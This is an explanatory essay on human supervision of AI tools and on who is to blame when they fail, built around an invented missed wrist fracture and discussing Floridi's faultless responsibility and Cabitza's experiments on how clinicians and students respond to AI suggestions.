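# Human supervision of AI tools and who is to blame when they fail

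## What it means to supervise an AI tool and to be to blame for its error

Human supervision of AI, which lawyers and engineers usually call human oversight, means putting a person in charge of what an AI system produces or does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system's operation and output and to intervene when harm threatens. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

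People expect the supervisor of an AI tool to catch errors before they hurt anyone, and to answer for any that get through. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Federico Cabitza are among those who argue that AI should remain an instrument in the supervisor's hands and not take the supervisor's place. Part of the appeal is that blame then seems easy to assign, because it falls on the person in control. Whether it is that easy depends on what "in control", "failed" and "responsible" mean, and people use these words loosely in everyday talk.

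### A missed fracture

In an invented but ordinary case, a patient comes to a hospital with a painful wrist after a fall. A doctor reads the X-ray with an AI tool that marks suspected fractures. The wrist is broken, but the tool marks nothing. The doctor also misses the fracture and signs a report that the bone is sound. The patient goes home without a cast, the bone heals crooked, and the hand never regains its full strength.

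Quite a few people and organisations had a part in this:

- The doctor looked at the image and signed the report.
- The hospital decided how the tool fits into the working day: how many images per shift, how much training, who reviews mistakes.
- The maker trained and tested the tool, set the threshold at which it marks a fracture, and wrote the instructions.
- The buyer (say, the purchasing office of a regional hospital group) picked this tool over its rivals and accepted its published error rate.
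- The regulator allowed the tool onto the market on the evidence that the maker supplied.

The list could be longer. In a similar example, about bleeding on head scans, Gaube and colleagues include a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, describe AI as a severe case of the "problem of many hands", in which so many actors influence an outcome that it is very hard to trace it fairly to any one of them. They exclude the AI system itself from moral or legal responsibility because, they argue, it cannot choose to act differently, but it can still be a cause of the harm.

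### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe how closely a person supervises an AI system. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the output or can override it.

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC), gives everyday examples of human supervision. A doctor who asks an AI system for possible diagnoses and then makes the diagnosis is in the loop. A driver whose GPS plans the route, and who can change the settings on the way, is on the loop. An online shop that lets software choose which products to recommend has left people out of the loop. Often people have to be left out because there are too many decisions for them to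 review. In another example, the ride-hailing company Grab left people out of matching drivers with passengers because it made over 5,000 matches a minute and a poor match seldom hurt anybody.

The spatial distinction is unclear in borderline cases, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the output takes effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer gives the human a limited time to veto", which an older scale of automation treats as neighbouring levels. A distracted supervisor blocks the action in the first arrangement and lets it through in the second.

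By this test, the radiologist is in the loop no matter how routine signing has become, because the report has no effect until the radiologist signs it.

The test applies to each decision separately, so one person can be in several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to intervene. Likewise, in the GPS example, picking a route at the start is a gate, while letting the device change it later is a switch.

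A human can be in the loop and still supervise poorly. Someone who clicks "approve" without looking is in the loop, but Baum and Laux would not call that person an overseer. They reserve the term for someone with the preparation and the position to monitor the system and intervene. Early in the debate about weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

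Some of the confusion about the phrase "human in the loop" comes from its history. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it has three origins. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise grave actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for further training. A hospital that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these. A doctor whose corrections mainly improve the next version of the tool is doing a different job from one who protects today's patient.

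### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studied people who oversee automatic machinery such as power plants and aircraft. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the job to managing staff: the supervisor gives general directions, the subordinates work out the details and report back in summary. They divide it into five functions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give as plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. (The 1984 report has "instruct" for "teach".)

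Planning means deciding what the machine is to do and when to shut it down. Teaching means putting that plan into the machine. Monitoring means watching normal operation and making small adjustments. Intervening means interrupting the automatic process, and learning means using experience to plan better next time. The simplest case in the 1984 report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other closely, whereas the supervisor uses lessons from experience to revise the plan only at long intervals.

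Sheridan's list is open to revision. A text on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists six functions, with diagnosing problems as a separate item before intervention. That extra item matters a good deal for the X-ray doctor, since nobody can correct a missed fracture without first noticing that something is wrong.

The list describes a single supervisor, but in a hospital several parties divide the work. The doctor, "the person in control" in the X-ray room, performs perhaps two of the five functions, monitoring and intervening, one image at a time. The maker, the buyer and the hospital did most of the planning and teaching months earlier, when they set the threshold and decided which images the tool would read. Learning depends on whether anyone connects the patient's crooked wrist with the signed report and tells someone who can change the settings.

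Baum and colleagues point out that monitoring is also the function people find hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other available evidence. It includes acting on a wrong suggestion and overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning.

The doctor may have shown the latter kind, if the fracture was visible and the image looked normal because it had no mark. Experiments are needed to find out how common this is in practice.

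### Four meanings of "the AI failed"

When the hospital investigates, someone will probably write that the AI failed. That sentence could report four quite different events.

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what it was specified to do. For example, a software update might crop the edge of every image, so that the tool never processes the broken part of the bone.

An expected error is a wrong output from a system working as specified, within its known error rate. If the maker of a tool states that it finds 90 of every 100 fractures, a hospital that sees 1,000 fractures a year should expect the tool to miss about 100 of them, even when everything is working properly.

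Misuse is the user's doing, as when a doctor uses a tool on a child even though the maker tested it only on adults and said so in the instructions.

Finally, the tool can be right and the person wrong. The tool marks the fracture, but the doctor dismisses the mark as a shadow, and the patient suffers the same harm. It would be false to say that the AI failed, even though the hospital got a wrong diagnosis from an AI-assisted process. Gaube and colleagues therefore want good oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

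In the case as described, the tool marked nothing, which rules out a wrongly dismissed mark and leaves the other three possibilities open. A malfunction and an expected error can look the same from the X-ray room. Porter and colleagues note that machine-learning systems are often "under-specified", meaning that they reach their outputs without a complete set of explicit instructions. The maker can mostly specify only an error rate, which shows up only over many cases. A tool that catches 90 in 100 fractures would usually miss between 4 and 16 in a batch of 100 by chance alone. Thirty misses would suggest that something has broken, or that the hospital's new X-ray machine produces images unlike those in the training data. Someone tracking the totals can see this, but a doctor looking at a single wrist can't.

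Expected errors are also where a supervisor should be most useful, but the benefit depends on how often the supervisor and the tool make the same mistakes. Suppose the doctor, working alone, would also miss 10 fractures in 100. If the doctor's misses were independent of the tool's, the two together would miss only 1 in 100. If the doctor just followed the tool, they would still miss 10. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere between, because some fractures are too faint for either to detect, and because automation bias makes the doctor more likely to repeat the tool's mistakes.

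### Five senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "failed". Porter and colleagues start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished four meanings: causing a harm, having duties in a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. Moral responsibility needs to be divided further, as Baum and colleagues do, into deserving blame and owing an explanation.

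These can be divided among several people in a single accident. Kiener (2024) discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. In a more detailed version, the accident happened because the brakes failed. It was the mechanic's job to maintain them, but the depot manager, short of time, had logged a brake check that nobody carried out, and the mechanic had no reason to doubt the log.

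| Sense | What it means | In the lorry case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one | The driver and the manager, among others |
| Duties of a role | Tasks and obligations that come with a position | The mechanic, for the brakes |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving moral criticism for the harm | The manager |
| Answerability | A duty to explain and respond to the harm, which can hold without fault | The driver, though not only the driver |
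| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for the harm or be punished for it | The company, for its employee's negligence |

Causation is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative, because it rules out almost no one. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm. The doctor's signature meets this test. So does the maker's threshold, if a lower one would have produced a mark, and so does the purchase of the tool, if a rival tool would have caught the fracture.

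For role duties, we should check whether the duty was reasonable to assign. Porter and colleagues ask that it be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A rule that the doctor must scrutinise every image would fail the last two conditions if the schedule allowed twenty seconds for each.

People can be liable without having done anything wrong. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this vicarious responsibility does not require the employer to have helped cause the harm. Porter and colleagues list causation as one of the conditions of liability, but in this case the employee causes the harm.

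Answerability is the least familiar of the five. Someone who is answerable owes the people affected an account of their conduct, and that account may clear the person who gives it. Baum and colleagues distinguish a justification, which shows that the conduct was not at fault, from an excuse, which admits the fault but shows that blame would be unfair. The question of blame arises only if the person has neither.

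Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe an answer for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. David Shoemaker argues that nobody can, because such a person never had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough, and Baum and colleagues adopt this view. The lorry driver had that opportunity when taking up driving. On this view, one person's answerability also doesn't reduce another's, so the doctor and the maker could each owe the patient a full account.

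### Control and knowledge

Blame has stricter requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the two classic ones, control and knowledge. In its example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem to be to blame, even though he pressed it freely. His excuse is much weaker if he never bothered to read a conspicuous warning sign above the button. Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are at fault for being ignorant.

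Porter and colleagues define the conditions of control and knowledge in a way that is easy to apply. A person has control if they could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the harm, for example because they were not under duress. A person has knowledge if they were not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues add that a person is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

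In the X-ray case, control depends on such things as whether the doctor had time to study the image and could have delayed the report to get a second opinion. Knowledge depends on whether the doctor knew, or should have known, that the tool misses one fracture in ten and which kinds it tends to miss. The same two questions apply to everyone else on the list. The maker knew the error rate but never saw this wrist, and the regulator could have kept the tool off the market but had no say in the hospital's schedule. Philosophers dispute how often the supervisor of an AI system meets both conditions. Some think that no person meets both for certain harms, and they call these cases responsibility gaps.

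## Floridi's argument that AI acts without understanding, so people must answer for it

Luciano Floridi directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale University and was previously a professor of philosophy and the ethics of information at Oxford. In 2021 he and Federico Cabitza published a book in Italian, *Intelligenza artificiale. L'uso delle nuove macchine* ("Artificial intelligence: the use of the new machines"). Floridi's argument is about what kind of thing AI is and what that implies about who must answer when it goes wrong, while Cabitza's is about how AI should present its output to experts.

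Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of one of Floridi's lectures, summarizes his core view: people have always assumed that acting intelligently requires being intelligent, and AI shows that it doesn't.

### The steps of the argument

Floridi developed the argument over some twenty years. Put together from several works, it runs roughly like this:

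1. AI can act successfully without understanding anything.
2. Moral responsibility requires understanding and intention.
3. So an AI system cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
4. Somebody has to answer for decisions that can seriously harm people.
5. So it is a mistake to hand such a decision to an AI system without naming a person who is responsible for it.

According to a reviewer in Gyneco AOGOI (2026), a magazine for Italian gynaecologists, Floridi argues in *La differenza fondamentale* ("The fundamental difference", November 2025) that AI is not a moral subject and cannot become one by growing more complex. On this view, delegating an ethically weighty decision without making clear which people are responsible is a conceptual error, even before it breaks any rule. The reviewer takes this to mean that doctors should keep an algorithm's recommendation separate from their own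 decision.

Without the fourth step, the argument would show only that the machine is not responsible, which leaves open that nobody is. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, defends something close to this step. When many people contribute to a harm, he writes, "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility", which he finds morally unacceptable and too risky in practice. That is a good reason to want someone to answer for the harm, but it doesn't show that any particular person deserves blame.

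### Acting without understanding

The first and best-known step of the argument is in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023), published a few months after ChatGPT came out. Floridi argues that language models work statistically on the form of a text, whereas people work with its meaning. The models still produce text that readers often cannot tell from human writing. He concludes that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent.

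Floridi's concept of "agency" requires the ability to have an effect and to learn to have a better one. A language model can learn in this way because training improves its behaviour, but a sea wave cannot.

Floridi argues that a machine can succeed at a task it doesn't understand, partly because people rebuild its surroundings to suit it, which he calls "enveloping". The introduction to a Syndicate symposium on his work illustrates this with a dishwasher. The machine doesn't wash plates the way a person does, but it gets them just as clean inside a closed box designed around it.

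The fracture tool from the X-ray case also has an envelope. It receives standard views in a standard file format, and its only task is to detect fractures. In that setting, it could find 90 out of 100 fractures without understanding what a wrist is for.

Much of Floridi's evidence in 2023 came from AI's failures. ChatGPT gave a silly answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He also noted that language models sometimes struggled with simple mathematics, including the numbers in crochet patterns. This evidence is much weaker now that AI systems prove major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Proof-checking software has verified some of the proofs.

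Floridi could reply that he claims machines can succeed without understanding, so one more success doesn't refute him. His theory even gives reason to expect such successes. In a passage quoted in the Syndicate symposium, he contrasts chess, where the rules generate every acceptable move, with football, where the rules only limit what players do anyway. He expects AI to excel wherever people can turn a task into something like chess. A formal proof is a good candidate, since the checker accepts or rejects every step.

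But if success is no evidence of understanding, as this reply assumes, it is hard to see why failures at crochet arithmetic should be strong evidence against it, since people who understand arithmetic also make mistakes. The claim then depends on a definition of understanding and hardly at all on what the machines can do. Finding a difficult proof also involves choosing among ideas that no rulebook lists, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding mathematics. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* had already rejected the label "intelligence-free" for systems like ChatGPT. The general claim that AI acts "without understanding" is much less secure now than it looked in 2023.

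### How much understanding the argument needs

Floridi's argument can rest on a weaker claim. To be responsible for a harm, someone needs to grasp what harm is and why it matters, and mathematical ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. If a ten-year-old proved a new theorem, we still wouldn't hold the child responsible for a missed fracture as we would a doctor.

Another defence of the third step doesn't depend on intelligence. Some philosophers argue that moral understanding requires feeling. On their view, one must have felt pain to know what it means to inflict it, and a system that feels nothing can at most keep a list of "values" with numbers for their importance. A system's ability to prove theorems doesn't count against this argument. But the argument assumes that AI systems feel nothing, which would need its own defence.

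The knowledge condition supports Floridi's argument less well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it requires that the person knows and can consider the possible consequences of an action. A current language model can list the consequences of an untreated wrist fracture in detail. The two sides disagree about whether producing that list counts as considering the consequences.

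So the third step seems defensible for today's systems, on the narrower ground that they lack moral understanding. The claim in the Italian review that no amount of added complexity could ever make AI a moral subject is much stronger. Brey (2014) more cautiously allows that advanced future systems such as robots may become capable of moral deliberation, but thinks they will probably still lack important features of full human agents.

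### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi doesn't deny that machines can do good and evil. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They give three criteria for being an agent:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
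- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Floridi's example is a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board, and each bead in it for a possible move. The operator removes beads for moves that led to a loss and adds beads for moves that led to a win. Someone who watches a long series of games sees a player that learns from experience and would call it an agent, but someone who can see inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and would not.

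An agent counts as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. It is then "accountable" for them in the special sense of being their source. It is also responsible only if it had the right sort of intentions for praise or blame to make sense. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, although the search is a game to the dog. Floridi also mentions Oedipus, who was accountable in this sense but not responsible, because he killed his father and married his mother after trying hard to avoid both.

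The distinction matters for what people do next. Nobody scolds an accountable machine. They repair it, disconnect it or delete it.

This sense of "accountable" is far weaker than answerability, since it applies even to a dog, which owes nobody an explanation. It is closer to causal responsibility, but it covers only causes that can act and adapt.

The fracture tool may not even be accountable in this sense. If it stays fixed between updates, as medical software commonly does, the doctor using it never sees it adapt. It also does nothing until it receives an image, so it would fail two of the three criteria. But an observer who followed it through several updates might think it learns, as with the matchboxes.

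*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, argues that an agent running on a table of rules it cannot modify is not a moral agent when seen as its designer sees it, and that the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. On this view, the maker of a fracture tool with fixed rules would be fully responsible for what the tool does.

### Is it an agent or an instrument?

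Floridi calls AI a new kind of agent but insists, in the same 2023 paper, that it should remain an instrument. He recommends using a language model as a tool for getting to know a text, and concludes that the best author is a human being who uses such a model proficiently and with insight.

An AI system can be both an agent and a tool, just as a sheepdog is an agent that the shepherd uses to move sheep. Floridi expects some people to become "shepherds of AI systems".

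But a shepherd controls a dog differently from how a carpenter controls a hammer. A hammer does nothing until someone swings it, so the person holding it is the obvious one to answer for any damage. A shepherd gives directions and can call the dog back, but the dog may still do something unexpected. Floridi notes in his 2016 paper that the law commonly applies strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to harm from animals and from defective products. So the more a tool behaves like an agent, the stronger the case for holding someone liable without fault, and the weaker the case for blaming the person in control. Floridi's theory treats AI as more like the dog than the hammer, so calling AI "only an instrument" doesn't settle who deserves blame.

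Several critics would rather avoid the word "agent". Van Lier wants to reserve it for entities that act autonomously and have things that are "up to" them. *Transforming Agency* (2024) denies that language models are autonomous agents and warns of dangers in the idea of "agency without intelligence". It treats the models as automata that can assist and extend the agency of their users.

In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano objects instead that separating agency from intelligence is less revolutionary than Floridi thinks. He is willing to call AI systems agents, but points out that new materialist philosophers had already attributed agency to matter itself.

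Brey's vocabulary is probably the most convenient for deciding who should answer for a failure. He calls artefacts "moral factors", parts of a network that affect how things turn out morally, without attributing moral agency to them. This lets us say that the tool contributed to the crooked wrist and that someone should fix it.

### From "not the machine" to "the user"

If the argument works and the fracture tool cannot be responsible, the doctor is still only one of at least five candidates in the X-ray case, along with the hospital, the maker, the buyer and the regulator. Being the last person involved in the decision does not by itself make the doctor responsible. It might also be that nobody meets the conditions for blame, as philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps maintain.

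Floridi's fifth step doesn't close this gap either, because it is a rule about arrangements made in advance. A hospital could comply by writing into its policy that the reporting doctor is responsible for every image. The doctor would then have a duty, even if the schedule left no time to fulfil it, and we would learn very little from the policy about whether the doctor deserved blame for the missed fracture.

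Blaming the maker is not straightforward either. Striano thinks that holding builders or trainers responsible for everything a learning machine later does, at least where they could not readily foresee it, would be like holding his parents or schoolteachers responsible for the article he is writing. This comparison is persuasive for behaviour that surprises everyone, but much less so for an expected error. Parents don't choose in advance how many mistakes their child will make, whereas the maker of the fracture tool set its threshold, measured how many fractures the tool would miss, and sold it on those terms.

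### Faultless responsibility

Floridi does not single out the user as the person who should answer for what an AI does. His 2016 paper starts from what he calls distributed moral actions, which are good or evil outcomes of many small acts that are each morally neutral. In the tragedy of the commons, for example, each villager does no harm by grazing a few animals on shared land, but together the villagers ruin the pasture.

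Floridi argues that ordinary ethics handles such cases badly because it focuses on intentions, and intentions don't combine the way causes do. If Alice means to do *a*, Bob means to do *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause *C*. If responsibility depends on intention, neither of them is responsible for *C*, and the inquiry ends.

He suggests starting from the other end, with whoever or whatever suffered the harm. If they are worse off, something needs to change, whatever anybody intended. The method borrows from the training of neural networks, which are programs made of many linked units. When such a network gives a wrong output, the training procedure works backwards through the links and adjusts each according to its contribution to the error. Floridi proposes to do the same with a group of people and organisations:

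1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the outcome, for example through laws, codes of conduct or incentives.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

"Fully" means that if ten agents contribute, each bears all of the responsibility, not a tenth of it. This default can change in the fourth step, if an agent shows that it was not involved or if there is reason to assign different degrees of responsibility.

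Two Dutch court cases show how the default and the exceptions work. Dutch traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, after a third cyclist had joined a pair, the Supreme Court ruled that all three were entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have put the situation right. In a 1931 case, up to three boats were allowed to moor next to one another on a river. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to do anything about it.

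Floridi also wants everyone to know the rule beforehand, so that ideally the harm never happens. Cyclists who know that all three will pay a fine have a reason to drop back, or to complain to the one joining them.

### The missed fracture as a network

Floridi's method is for cases in which the individual acts are neutral, so assume a version of the X-ray case in which nobody was careless. The doctor looked at the image for as long as the schedule allowed. The other parties also behaved normally for their line of work. Each could nevertheless have done something to make the next miss less likely:

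| Party | Blameless contribution | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Read the image at the usual pace and signed | Send doubtful images for a second reading |
| Hospital | Set a normal number of images per shift | Allow more time, and tell doctors about fractures they missed |
| Maker | Chose a threshold that avoids too many false alarms | Lower it, or warn about the kinds of fracture the tool misses |
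| Buyer | Trusted a good published error rate | Test the tool on the hospital's own images first |
| Regulator | Approved the tool on the maker's evidence | Require reports of misses after approval |

By default, Floridi would hold all five fully responsible for the crooked wrist. It then matters whether they are more like the cyclists or the boat owners. With twenty seconds per image and no right to refuse work, the doctor resembles the owner of a boat that was already moored. The hospital could have changed the schedule, so it resembles the owner of the fourth boat. With plenty of time and a colleague next door to ask, the doctor would be more like one of the cyclists.

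A doctor who signed without looking would still be at fault in the ordinary sense, and Floridi says explicitly that individuals remain responsible for their misbehaviour.

### Is it fair, and does it fit the argument?

One objection is that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for harm they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi calls this objection reasonable and accepts part of it. He thinks that some cases are tragic and that people do become responsible through bad luck. In other cases, advance notice makes up for some of the unfairness, because people can adjust their behaviour. He concedes in a footnote that not everyone is equally able to do so. A successful executive can oppose a bad policy or resign, while a young employee may not be able to. The same would apply to a junior radiologist who wants to object to the schedule.

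A lot depends on what "responsible" means here, and Floridi's wording pulls in two directions. He describes the contributors as open to blame and praise, but he also states that the purpose is to prevent harm and not to blame or punish anyone. In this version of the case the contributors did nothing wrong, so they don't meet the usual conditions for blameworthiness. It makes more sense to read faultless responsibility as a kind of answerability, with a duty to help put things right. (Whether people can be morally answerable without any fault is a large question, and it comes up again with AI agents.)

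The five-step argument has a further difficulty. Its second step excludes machines by making intention a condition of responsibility, but faultless responsibility does not require intention. Under the 2016 paper's account, members of the network need only be able to regulate their own actions, interact and learn. Floridi accepts that some artificial agents can do this, such as the software bots that made about 15% of all edits to Wikipedia in 2014. If "responsible" means deserving blame, the argument excludes machines but may also exclude all the blameless people. In the faultless sense, the people are responsible, but so are some machines.

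The argument can be repaired by making it about answerability throughout. A patient with a crooked hand can reasonably demand an explanation from the hospital or the fracture tool's maker, and expect them to stand by it, pay for treatment and change what they do. People can retrain the tool, but it cannot take on any of these obligations. This supports the conclusion that people must answer for what AI does, but gives no reason to single out any one of them.

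Floridi regards blaming a single prominent person as a crude version of his own method. Societies already hold chief executives and generals responsible for mistakes they knew nothing about, partly, he suggests, because they lack a better way to allocate responsibility. Blaming only the doctor would be even cruder, because the doctor didn't direct the others. One can therefore agree with Floridi that AI should stay under human supervision without accepting that the supervisor alone should answer for its errors.

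Spreading responsibility this widely can make people too cautious, a problem Floridi also discusses. Cyclists might stop riding in pairs in case a third turns up. In the hospital, the maker might lower the threshold until the tool marks half of all healthy wrists, and doctors might order a second scan for everybody. Floridi's remedies include insurance and making each party's responsibility proportional to its ability to avoid the harm. The second seems right, but it means someone has to work out how much the doctor could really have done.

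## Cabitza's argument that AI should inform experts rather than advise them as an equal

How much the X-ray doctor could have done about the missed fracture depends partly on what the tool showed. Federico Cabitza, a professor of human-computer interaction at the University of Milano-Bicocca and Floridi's co-author on the 2021 book, has studied this question in a series of experiments, mostly with doctors. His argument is about how people react to a finished answer from a machine, and it depends little on whether the machine understands what a wrist is.

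Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021) set out the argument in *The need to move away from agential-AI*. By "agential" AI they mean a system that its designers present as an agent with views of its own, which looks at a case and gives a diagnosis as a colleague would. (Other writers use the word differently. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework*, reserve it for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, which so far means living things.) The argument goes roughly like this:

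1. Designers usually picture one person working with one AI system, and treat both as agents that interpret the case.
2. People react to the machine's interpretation as they would to somebody's opinion. Some accept it too readily, and others reject it because it comes from a machine.
3. Over time, people who lean on such verdicts lose skill and get used to avoiding responsibility.
4. Expert decisions mostly come out of groups, whose members share a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down.
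5. So designers should build AI as a set of tools that helps a group to think, and leave the deciding to the group.

The second step describes two opposite mistakes, and a more accurate AI would not fix both. Greater accuracy makes it more tempting to stop checking the AI's output, and it may do little for a doctor who distrusts machines anyway. The third step relies on other people's research because the 2021 paper did not measure skill or responsibility.

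Floridi calls AI a new kind of agent. Cabitza would prefer designers to stop making it look like one.

### A tool that gives no verdict

Their alternative is a "knowledge artifact", a computer tool that a group creates, maintains or adopts to support work such as solving problems and making decisions. They call the group a *ba*, a Japanese word for a place or field, borrowed from the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka. They use it to mean competent people who interpret cases together and learn from them.

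The output of a knowledge artifact is incomplete on purpose. Cabitza and colleagues want it to contain several indications, possibly contradictory, which people have to put together like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle with some pieces missing. They list eight functions. For a wrist X-ray, the tool might offer:

- facts about the training images, such as how many specialists labelled them and how often they agreed
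- the areas of this image that tell the model most
- the most similar past wrists, and the most different ones
- a way to change some details of the case and see what follows
- estimates of how difficult those specialists would have found the image, how confident they would have been, and how far they would have agreed (three separate functions)
- a list of the arguments that people have made about the case, showing which of them conflict

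If the tool estimates high difficulty, low confidence and low agreement, the group should suspect that the labels on similar training images were doubtful. The tool can also abstain from choosing a diagnosis when none scores above a threshold, which the users may set.

In the original X-ray case, a knowledge artifact might have shown two similar wrists, one of them broken, and warned that specialists often disagree about such images. That could well have made the doctor look again, if there was time. A hospital that allows twenty seconds per image leaves doctors no time to piece together evidence, let alone discuss it as a group.

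In *Open, multiple, adjunct*, Cabitza and Natali (2022) later listed adjectives for such tools, including "cautious" and "vague". They put the most stress on "adjunct", which means that the tool is an addition to the way people already make decisions.

### Two wrong diagnoses

The 2021 paper reports two experiments. In the first, clinicians read three electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers asked them to imagine that their hospital had bought a certified AI system with an accuracy of 96–97%, and that a cardiologist with 26 years of experience had disagreed with it about these three cases. The clinicians saw both diagnoses and could confirm either one or reject both. Both diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers decided at random which to attribute to the AI and which to the cardiologist.

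The clinicians confirmed one of the wrong diagnoses 70% of the time, choosing the colleague's in 57% of those cases and the AI's in 43%. Cardiologists rejected both diagnoses more often than other clinicians did (35% against 18%), and so did the more experienced readers (50% against 25%). The less skilled readers thought the AI more reliable than the highly skilled ones did.

Because the labels were random, the preference for the colleague's diagnosis presumably came from the label. Cabitza and colleagues call this "prejudice against the machine", which may be too harsh. The clinicians knew the AI's accuracy but not the colleague's, and a senior cardiologist's objection to a diagnosis is some evidence that the case is one of the 3–4% the AI gets wrong.

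The 70% figure is harder to interpret, because many of the clinicians might have made the same mistakes without any suggestion. The researchers saw this problem and, four months later, sent the same panel a second survey with the same ECGs but no suggested diagnoses. The paper gives no results from that survey, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers the suggestions caused.

The result also fits the theory less well than it first appears. The paper names agential AI as the main source of harm, but more clinicians followed a wrong colleague than a wrong AI. This looks like a general tendency to defer to other people's opinions, which a group discussion could make worse.

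The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of participants, with 73 clinicians in one place and 75 in another. It reports 246 interpretations, although 75 people reading three ECGs each would produce only 225.

### A geography quiz

The second experiment was a geography quiz for students, with 24 multiple-choice questions and six teams. Everybody first answered each question alone, and then the team gave a joint answer. The researchers used an earlier quiz to sort the students by ability, and gave each kind of team a different arrangement:

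| Teams | Score in the earlier quiz | Arrangement | Members' own answers | Team answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs (two teams of three) | 67% | One member answers, and may consult an agent-like AI (85% accurate) and then a teammate | 37% | 62.5% |
| Aurigae (two teams of five) | 44% | A weaker AI (46% accurate) gives its answer before a group discussion | 34% | 54% |
| Legionaries (two teams of five) | 41% | Free discussion without AI | 48% | 73% |

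The students who had done worst in the earlier quiz used no AI and got the best team score. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that discussion mattered more than any AI support, and that AI may be more useful for starting a discussion than as an oracle.

This is very weak evidence. The teams differed in ability, size, the accuracy of their AI and the rules for discussion, so nobody can say which of these caused the difference in scores. The 73% is the average of one team that scored 88% and another that scored 58%, which is no better than the weaker Centaur team. The difference between the Legionaries and the Centaurs was not statistically significant. The paper also says the researchers selected 16 participants, but the teams add up to 26.

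The claim that the Aurigae improved more than the Centaurs depends on which earlier scores are used for comparison. Compared with the earlier quiz, the Aurigae gained 10 points and the Centaurs lost 5. But the earlier quiz had some easy questions, and the researchers had picked the Centaurs for their high scores in it, which were probably partly due to luck. Compared with their members' own answers to the same 24 questions, the Centaurs gained about 25 points and the Aurigae about 20.

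If the agent-like AI really was 85% accurate on these questions, a Centaur team could have got about 20 of them right by copying it every time. On average the Centaurs got 15. The arrangement failed in that they relied on the AI too little, whereas people usually worry about teams relying on it too much.

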